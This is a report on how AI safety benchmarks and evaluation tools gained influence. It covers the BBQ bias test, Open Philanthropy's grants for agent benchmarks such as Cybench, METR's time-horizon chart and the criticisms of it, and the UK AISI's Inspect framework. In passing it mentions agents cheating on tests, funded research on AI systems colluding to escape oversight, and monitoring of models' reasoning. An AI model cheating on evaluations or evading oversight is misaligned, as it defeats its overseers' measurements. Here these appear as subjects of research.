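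Desai and colleagues also checked the announcements of 11 model releases between April 2025 and March 2026 for the benchmarks in their sample. Eight releases reported MMLU or a harder version of it. Very few of the sample's 39 safety benchmarks appeared. BBQ, a test of social bias, was in three releases, and WMDP and a sycophancy test were in one. The companies may have used other safety tests, including private ones, so the count doesn't measure how much safety testing they did, but it does suggest that a typical published safety benchmark has little chance of appearing in a major release.

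### BBQ, from publication to company reports

BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, is one of the few that succeeded. It covers nine kinds of bias, including race, religion and age. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The text does not contain the answer, so a model should choose "not answerable", but a model that relies on a stereotype may choose John. Other questions include the missing information, to check that a model will give an answer when it has grounds for one.

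Ren and colleagues found that scores on the questions with full information had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. BBQ's creators had presented the questions with full information as a point of comparison, but by 2024 Google DeepMind was reporting results on them as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues concluded that a benchmark's creators can't control its use by explaining what it is for.

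OpenAI reported BBQ accuracy for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 releases. Yet their tests suggest that BBQ accuracy measures reasoning more than bias. Its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks, and 0.18 higher among the newer models. In the gym question, a prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that fails to notice that the text gives no answer. A company can therefore raise its model's BBQ accuracy by improving reasoning, without doing anything about bias. BBQ also has a bias score, but companies report it less often.

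BBQ has clearly changed what some companies report, but there is much less evidence that it changed research. People were already building tests of bias in language models before 2022, and nobody seems to have compared what researchers studied before and after they began to use BBQ. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have used it to adjust their models' training, but a score in a release can't show whether they did.

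## Open Philanthropy's $25 million call for agent benchmarks

A funder can pay other people to build benchmarks for a neglected subject, as Open Philanthropy did with a request for proposals in November 2023. It wanted tests of agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or opening a web page, and a program carries them out and reports the results back to the model. By the time the call closed in July 2024, it had led to $25 million in grants.

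Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects in a few industries. Existing benchmarks did little to resolve this disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people who feared AI and people who didn't made similar predictions about benchmark scores but still disagreed about the danger. Open Philanthropy hoped harder and more realistic tests would bring the two sides closer. Sceptics should take the risks more seriously if agents did well, and worried experts should relax for the time being if they did badly. Policymakers could then base safety rules on a scientific consensus.

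The call gave priority to three properties:

- Construct validity. A high score should mean that agents can have a large effect on the real world, so the tasks should preferably come from real jobs. A good chess score would tell sceptics and believers very different things.
- Consequential tasks. The hardest tasks should take a human expert at least a few hours, and it should matter if an agent can do them. An extreme example was Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars.
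- A continuous scale. Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, so that they give some warning. Several earlier benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50%. Partial credit and a mixture of easy and hard tasks might prevent such jumps.

Open Philanthropy expected to pay $0.3–3 million per project over six months to two years. To get the properties it wanted, it would accept a test that was expensive to run, needed human graders or had only ten or twenty tasks.

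Open Philanthropy would not fund tests of agents' values or their resistance to jailbreaks. The benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities, so a high score on Ren and colleagues' correlation test would not be a flaw.

### A survey on whether the call would do harm

A good measure of capabilities can also help people increase them. High scores may attract investors, and engineers can use the tests to choose between designs. Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, expected it to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm. Before going ahead, she sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on extreme risks from AI for several years.

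She worried about the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take a risky step on their own, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if most of the others would advise against it.

Of the 30 people who replied, 11 were positive about the call, 14 leaned positive, four didn't know and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less favourable, with 11 feeling torn.

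Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four with no idea. He thought evaluations might miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Even if evaluations worked, he saw no workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities. He would rather have put the effort into hard limits on capabilities straight away.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive but said his answer depended on how the money was spent. He would have opposed spending $5 million to train advanced models on a wide variety of games. He thought training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine.

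Cotra chose the sample herself. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from Soares's institute, but she told them what she thought in the invitation. The seventeen respondents who let her name them included two of her colleagues at Open Philanthropy and her husband, Paul Christiano. In the main question, she told people to ignore what else the funder could do with its resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the most favourable answer, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

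The missing replies matter less, because even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. The survey therefore served its narrow purpose of finding out whether most of a group of informed colleagues wanted to stop the call. It couldn't show how much the call would speed up AI, and the respondents judged a draft plan rather than the projects Open Philanthropy later chose.

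### From grants to benchmarks

The largest award in the table below went to a team led by Percy Liang. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, dates the award to July 2024 in *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reproduces some of the grant records.

| Recipient | Amount | What the project tests | Grant record |
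|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Replicating and conducting research | Open Philanthropy |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
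| Princeton University (Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University (Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research | Longterm Wiki |
| University of Illinois Foundation | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web-based office work | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Open Philanthropy |
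| Straumli | $400,000 | Cyberattacks | Open Philanthropy |

These 11 grants total $13.7 million, a little over half of the $25 million. The five cybersecurity grants account for 58% of the $13.7 million.

The Stanford grant has the clearest results. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions in which teams break into a practice system to find a secret string of text, the "flag". It measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranged from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The best models at the time solved some tasks that took the fastest team up to 11 minutes, but none that took longer.

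Zhang and colleagues broke each task into smaller questions to give partial credit. In one task, the agent had to work out which file contained a password, find a second fault in the login system and then capture the flag. GPT-4o scored 4/5, missing one question but answering the last correctly. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown the missed question.

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart used Cybench in their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, a February 2025 follow-up to the 2023 call. They also used LAB-Bench, another product of the 2023 call, which tests biology research skills such as designing protocols and reading figures. Public bodies were using both benchmarks on some of the most advanced models within months of the first call closing, while few of the safety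 benchmarks in the previous section reached that level of use.

It is less clear what would have happened without the grants. Stanford published Cybench only a month after its award, so much of the work must have been done before then. AISI and OpenAI already had tests based on hacking competitions, and a 2023 US executive order had called for more work on such benchmarks. But outsiders couldn't run the AISI and OpenAI tests, whereas Stanford released its tasks and code publicly. The money probably did more to produce and support a good shared test than to make people care about the subject.

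The Carnegie Mellon grant seems to have produced *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024). Graham Neubig, who led the funded project, is one of its authors, and its subtitle repeats the phrase "consequential real-world tasks" from the call. The benchmark simulates a small software firm with its own internal websites and colleagues played by a language model. Agents attempt 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance and other office work. In one, the agent has to contact the right finance director to resolve ambiguous questions.

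An agent earns points for each stage it completes, but half the credit depends on finishing the task:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times \text{finished}$$

Here "finished" is 1 if the agent completes every stage and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns six of eight points scores 0.375, and one that earns all eight scores 1. In an updated version of the paper, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on average. These figures imply it earned about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it did not finish.

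That result could do little to settle the dispute that had motivated the call, because sceptics could cite the 70% of tasks that the agent failed and worried experts the 30% it completed by itself. Xu and colleagues call the picture "nuanced" and warn against using it to predict the loss of whole jobs. They also describe the tasks as well-scoped administrative and coding work, so the benchmark did not cover the most consequential tasks that Open Philanthropy had in mind.

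Both teams kept several conveniences that the call did not require. TheAgentCompany has many tasks, runs entirely on the user's own computers and scores most stages automatically. These features make other researchers more likely to adopt a benchmark, but it is hard to make a task both easy to score and important enough to change an expert's mind.

### Grants to people who build agents

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the grants to Carnegie Mellon and Princeton because both professors were themselves developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who led the Princeton project, had described his goal as building autonomous systems that learn from experience and human knowledge. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which makes an open-source programming agent. The critic worried that a safety funder was paying people to advance AI capabilities.

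Open Philanthropy had anticipated some of this. Applicants had to report how well at least one agent did on their test, so every project needed a working agent. Max Nadeau, who helped write the call, told applicants at a webinar that he expected most of the effort to go into measuring agents' performance rather than improving it. The rules also excluded projects whose main aim was to improve agents.

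One person who replied to the critic argued that it can be right to fund someone who does both useful and harmful work, if the grant pays for more of the useful kind. He added that a funder can check fairly easily whether a benchmark is good, and that building one may take up time the researcher would have spent on capabilities. He thought that without this benchmark, developers would aim at a similar one, but people trying to understand AI progress might have nothing as good. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants because he suspected that most such projects are underwhelming.

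In another reply, a commenter suggested that funding two respected academics might make safety research more attractive to others at universities. The commenter thought the roughly $1.6 million would almost certainly be worth it if ten more people were working on AI safety a year later because of the grants, but probably not if only one was. Nobody seems to have counted how many people the grants brought into the field.

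TheAgentCompany partly supports the critic. Xu and colleagues ran every model with OpenHands, the agent from Neubig's company, so the benchmark also showed what that agent could do. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a capabilities paper, built on the simulated firm to study general-purpose agents that work with a very large set of software tools. The paper used TheAgentCompany partly for its realism, which Open Philanthropy had also wanted.

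The call probably made little difference to the speed of AI development. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to improve agents, and other benchmarks to aim at, such as SWE-Bench for programming and WebArena for using websites. None of the 11 grants in the table funded the kind of large training run that Habryka feared. It is not clear which published benchmark came out of the Princeton software engineering grant.

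The call therefore served both purposes, through different benchmarks. Public institutes used Cybench and LAB-Bench to look for dangerous abilities, while TheAgentCompany has been more useful to people who study and build agents. In Cotra's survey, Jonathan Uesato had favoured the call but was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities, because he thought they had a clearer safety purpose and were less likely to advance AI in general.

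Even for Cybench and LAB-Bench, which the institutes used, there seems to be no public evidence that a score changed the timing or terms of a release. Both of the models tested went on sale. Soares's objection therefore still stands, since a measurement prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Open Philanthropy also concedes that Cybench measures only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability, so a very low score can be reassuring, but a high score does not prove that a model could cause a disaster.

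### Two more calls, then fewer

The 2025 call on evaluations took account of these weaknesses. Experts still disagreed widely about what AI would be able to do, and the call gave a new reason for funding tests. Some companies had promised to take precautions once their models reached certain capabilities. People who disagree about when that will happen can still support such promises, but the companies need reliable tests to tell when the precautions are due.

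This time, Open Philanthropy accepted only benchmarks directly relevant to global catastrophes. It expected the tasks to challenge world-class experts, probably for days, because existing tests were becoming too easy for models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of five LAB-Bench categories. The best score on FrontierMath, which contains extremely difficult maths problems, had risen from under 2% to 25%. Gradual scoring, one of the three priorities in 2023, had become a bonus. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records a $3.39 million gift under this call for a test that covers a cyberattack from start to finish.

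A separate Open Philanthropy call on technical safety, *Request for Proposals* (2025), set aside about $40 million for 21 subjects. It marked favourite subjects with a star and used a dagger to warn applicants off others. It invited benchmarks for interpretability methods and called for work on finding a model's concepts to diversify beyond sparse autoencoders. Open Philanthropy was openly trying to change the direction of research, and offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million to do so.

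*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted the funder's grants by subject and counted $28 million for technical safety in 2024, of which 68% was for evaluations and benchmarks, mostly because of the 2023 call. Funding for everything else had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. The analysis took a few hours and relied mainly on the names of the grants, so the exact shares are doubtful, but only very large errors would reverse the pattern. Its conclusion resembles Soares's objection.

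The total later rose. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), published under Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, puts the funder's commitments at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. These figures cover security and field-building as well as technical research, so they are not comparable with the $28 million. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

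Yet as the money grew, the funder closed several of its open calls. It stopped accepting proposals on evaluations in April 2025, after about ten weeks, and directed applicants to its call on AI governance. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on governance, that call closed in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling important gaps.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, explains the decision. Staff had identified dozens of projects they thought someone should start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and better ways to monitor models' written reasoning. They had not received good applications for many of these, so they decided to work out what was missing, recruit a founder and help set up the project. This takes far more staff time per dollar granted than reviewing applications.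 The post estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

A commenter who has recommended grants for another funder doubted the shortage, and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants money from other sources, its next project falls below the funder's standard, or its request is awaiting review. This is plausible, but the funder was advertising for staff, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. It has also found ways to save staff time. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation.

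### Raising money for a tool

The team from the beginning of this report, three engineers interested in how groups of AI agents go wrong together, would have struggled to qualify for the 2023 call, which excluded tests of agents' alignment. By early 2025, the same funder had starred tests of whether AI systems could collude to escape human oversight. The problem had not changed much in those 15 months, but a team with the right proposal would have had only a short time to submit it, so it makes sense to have a prototype and a budget ready before a call appears.

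The 2023 call also suggests that a builder should already be working close to the subject. Liang had commented on a draft of the call before his team won a grant, and Shuyan Zhou, who led the work on WebArena, went on to help build TheAgentCompany. This fits Myers's finding that funding shifts scientists only slightly from their past work. A funder who wants to attract people whose work is further from the subject may have to seek them out, as Coefficient Giving now does.

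With fewer open calls, a team may do better to approach grantmakers directly and explain what research is impossible without its tool. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a training placement with the funder. The trainee's tasks include pitching neglected work to possible grantees and drafting parts of future calls, which suggests that open competitions may return. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* offers support to founders of ambitious new safety initiatives and pays a bounty for successful referrals. It would suit someone who wants to run an organisation more than someone who wants to write one good library and hand it over.

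Established groups have another advantage, which is that they can return for more funding. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received a $68 million renewal over three years, partly to expand its benchmarking. Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois project on hacking, received another $265,000 in April 2025, nine months after the call had closed, according to Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*.

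A newcomer may need to start with a smaller funder. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving told applicants that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally get their money elsewhere. Manifund runs a programme that lets chosen individuals give away small budgets. According to *Regranting in 2026*, the programme provided the first $143,000 for a research group called Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, an alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund picked this success to raise money for the programme, so it is weak evidence of how such grants usually turn out, but it shows that a small grant can keep a project going until a large funder takes an interest.

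Even a funder that has issued an open call may cut back before making grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting closed on 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. A team that had built its tool to suit that call would have had to look for another funder, and perhaps another use for the tool.

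## METR's time horizon: a measurement that entered public debate

Open Philanthropy had wanted tests whose scores would rise gradually and mean the same thing to sceptics and worried experts. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the best-known measure of this kind in March 2025. It expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though it is usually much faster when it succeeds. Richard Ngo had suggested in 2023 that people describe AI systems by comparing them with experts given a fixed amount of time, and METR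 collected the data to do it.

### How METR builds the measure

1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score. The original 170 came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.
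2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR had no usable times, its researchers estimated the length.
3. The agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

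$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The fit gives two numbers for each agent, the horizon h and the steepness β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

Take an invented agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. The curve fits these results exactly when h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The odds of success are then simply h/t, which is 4 to 1 for the 15-minute tasks and 1 to 4 for the four-hour ones. On a two-hour task the odds are 1 to 2, a 33% chance. For any success rate p, a research note by METR (2026) gives the horizon as

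$$h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The invented agent's 80% horizon is therefore 60 × 0.25 = 15 minutes. In the original study, real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

The curve doesn't show how much an agent's success varies among tasks of similar length. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

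All this took a lot of labour. The paper has 26 authors, and its human attempts add up to 2,529 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the attempts alone would have cost about $250,000. Testing a new model usually takes METR at least a week or two, partly because people have to check whether the agent cheated.

### The trend and the end of the scale

When METR first published the measure, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the leading model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. METR plotted horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, and the models fell close to a straight line, which means the horizon had been doubling at a steady rate. The current version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

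Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Reaching that from 50 minutes takes about 7.6 doublings, or 4.3 years at 207 days per doubling, which gives a date of mid-2029, matching their central estimate. They warned that the calculation left out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the results applied to real work.

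In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* announced a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which took people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the previous suite. METR also moved its testing to Inspect, the UK government's evaluation software. The new suite changed some models' time horizons considerably. The table gives the horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite |
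|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so recent progress looked faster. The doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

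Models soon outgrew the revised suite too. By March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its research note on modelling showed how easily such an estimate could change. METR had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons by as much as a quarter. Excluding publicly available tasks would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the change improved its results. This happened because the model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

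In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This was the last regular update.

In November, METR published a broader assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, it includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

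### Who used the number

Forecasters adopted the measure quickly. In August 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used it in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* to check his earlier view that AI might improve very fast that year. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then, but they had not. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, without very large jumps.

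Ajeya Cotra, who had led Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks and later joined METR, had to revise her forecasts upward. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the revised suite, says the faster trend suggests that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away.

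AI companies publish a system card, a report on capabilities and risks, with each major model. METR contributes to some of these cards, and it no longer has to base its contributions on a time horizon. For the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. METR worked without pay and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it.

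The press gave the chart a much larger audience. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph". Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, called it the most famous chart in AI but warned that it might soon be obsolete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who wrote in 2025 that many people first came across the argument for AI's importance through METR's benchmark.

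Campaigners also used the chart. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. They also cite Jacob Steinhardt's comparison of the chart with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped to focus climate policy. They make the claim about campaigners in the introduction to a statistical paper and do not test it. Bengio had warned about AI for years before the chart existed, so it may have given him a better illustration without changing his position.

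### Changed forecasts and changed research

Several researchers have built on the measure. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether METR's results fit a simple rule: an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a person would take. Under this rule, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses AI models' performance on a task to estimate how long it would take a person, which could save benchmark builders the expense of timing people. Nguyen and Fithian, who work in a university statistics department, were able to reanalyse the chart without running any agents because METR's data are public.

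METR clearly prompted this research, but nearly all of it is about measuring capabilities. It doesn't show that anyone left another safety problem to work on measurement, or that the chart led people to work on problems such as deception or oversight. A researcher who comes to expect powerful AI in three years has a good reason to drop a ten-year project. Greenblatt and Cotra recorded changes in their forecasts, but nobody seems to have checked whether people who changed their forecasts also changed their research.

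### Criticisms and METR's replies

Much of the 2025 trend depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most for that year's models. Most were cybersecurity competitions and machine learning exercises, which AI companies were training their models to do anyway. Passing one or two more tasks could significantly lengthen a model's time horizon.

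Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, accepted much of this in a note for METR (2026). A company can train a model on any task that a program can score, so METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real ability. Kwa called this hard. He also warned against applying the horizon to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had found that horizons in maths were similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

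The human times are another weak point. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR lacked valid ones for 29% of the revised suite and for 26 of the 31 longest tasks. METR also ignored failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler accounted for these failures, which raised horizons by 28–47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This supports METR's position that the slope is more reliable than any one model's horizon. That position would not hold if METR had misjudged long tasks more than short ones, and Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that this could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

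The choice of whom to time matters even more. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

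Extrapolation is much less certain than the past trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the results, all equally well. The horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 with steady exponential growth, but could do so as early as July 2028 with one kind of accelerating growth. Kwa agrees that speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught". He notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about how growth accelerates can move the arrival of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050. He still defends the paper's forecast of a one-month horizon by about 2030.

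The most serious objection is that real work is less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues had tested for this by rating tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. That is some reassurance about the trend, though even the messier tasks were scored automatically, which real work rarely is.

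Evidence from workplaces has since strengthened the objection. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure those long horizons; forecasters inferred them from a different index of AI ability, so the comparison counts more against the extrapolations than against METR's data. Still, it shows that anyone who treated the chart as a forecast of office work could be badly wrong. METR's November tasks on judgement partly address the objection, and Sayash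 Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed them but said that much more work is needed.

### A tool with few users and a large audience

TransformerLens could affect research only if people installed it, whereas most of the people influenced by METR's chart have seen it but never run the test behind it. They couldn't run all of the test, because METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private to stop companies from training on them. If the test redirects research, it does so mainly by producing a result that persuades people, which is also what an advocate tries to do.

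Unlike a campaign, METR publishes its data and code, which is how critics found so many faults, and Kwa has written at length about conclusions the evidence doesn't support. This openness probably makes the chart more convincing, but people still misread it because screenshots circulate without the confidence intervals or caveats.

METR also has little control over what people conclude from the chart. Nguyen and Fithian presume that it persuaded many people that investing in AI would bring returns, and that it also helped those who wanted to slow AI down. A campaigner can attach a demand to an argument, but the chart shows only a steep trend, which readers can take as a reason to support a pause or to buy shares.

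## Inspect: a government's evaluation software and who pays to maintain it

METR now runs its time-horizon tests on Inspect, an evaluation framework that AISI released in May 2024. AI testers in the British and American governments also use it. Its lead developer, JJ Allaire, previously worked on RStudio, a popular program for statistical work. UKAuthority reported that when Inspect launched, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, hoped it could be "a building block" for other safety institutes, research organisations and universities.

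### From a question to a score

UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation goes through a small hacking test like those in Cybench, where an agent has to find a hidden flag. The person writing the test supplies the first four parts below, mostly by naming ready-made components, and Inspect produces the fifth.

1. The dataset is a table of samples, each with an input and a target. Here the input is a challenge with any files the agent needs, and the target is the flag.
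2. The solver gets an answer from the model. For a quiz question, one call to the model is enough. In this test, the solver is an agent, which keeps running commands until it submits an answer. It has three attempts and a limit of 30 messages.
3. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's commands run, away from the researcher's own files.
4. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. A question about how to store passwords has many acceptable answers, so for that kind of test the scorer can ask a language model whether the answer agrees with the target. By default, the model under test grades itself, so a careful researcher will choose a different grader.
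5. The log records the messages, commands and scores. The researcher can open it in a browser to see how the agent found the flag or where it went wrong.

A researcher can test another company's model by changing the model's name in the command that starts the test. Inspect can connect to more than 20 providers.

Before Inspect, evaluators repeated the same setup work for every new test. When UK AISI introduced Inspect Cyber, an add-on for hacking tests, it explained that people had to set up a sandbox, connect an agent to a model and write scripts each time. This took time away from designing the systems for the agent to attack, and because setups differed, it was hard for other teams to reuse the tests or check the results.

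Many organisations also wrote their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code with little outside review, according to Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals*. AISI launched the Inspect Evals library in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact in London and the Vector Institute in Canada. It collects benchmarks in Inspect's format, so that a researcher can run even a complicated one like Cybench with a single command.

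### Organisations that gave up their own software

Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework when it began a three-month trial of Inspect. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, switching would give Apollo less control over the design, might mean longer waits for new features, and could require weeks of work to convert its old tests. But Apollo had found converting tests for partners who used other software "quite painful", and it expected Inspect to gain features that Apollo would need months to build. It was also impressed that Inspect's developers added many features the morning after it asked for them. Apollo decided to build all its new tests on Inspect.

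METR developed its own framework, Vivaria, in 2023 and later switched to Inspect (METR, 2026). It now recommends Inspect for new projects (METR, *Vivaria*). METR also built Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect evaluations on many cloud machines, manages access to the models and stores the results in a database (METR, *Hawk*).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the US government, also uses Inspect to run evaluations. According to Michael Schmatz of AISI, CAISI based its version of Cybench on the public one in Inspect Evals.

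By November 2024, more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect, and the library offered dozens of evaluations. The library had more than 70 evaluations by July 2025 and more than 90 by September. In 2026, AISI counted over 240 contributors to Inspect and over 200 evaluations in the library. Many of these evaluations are conversions of published benchmarks rather than new tests.

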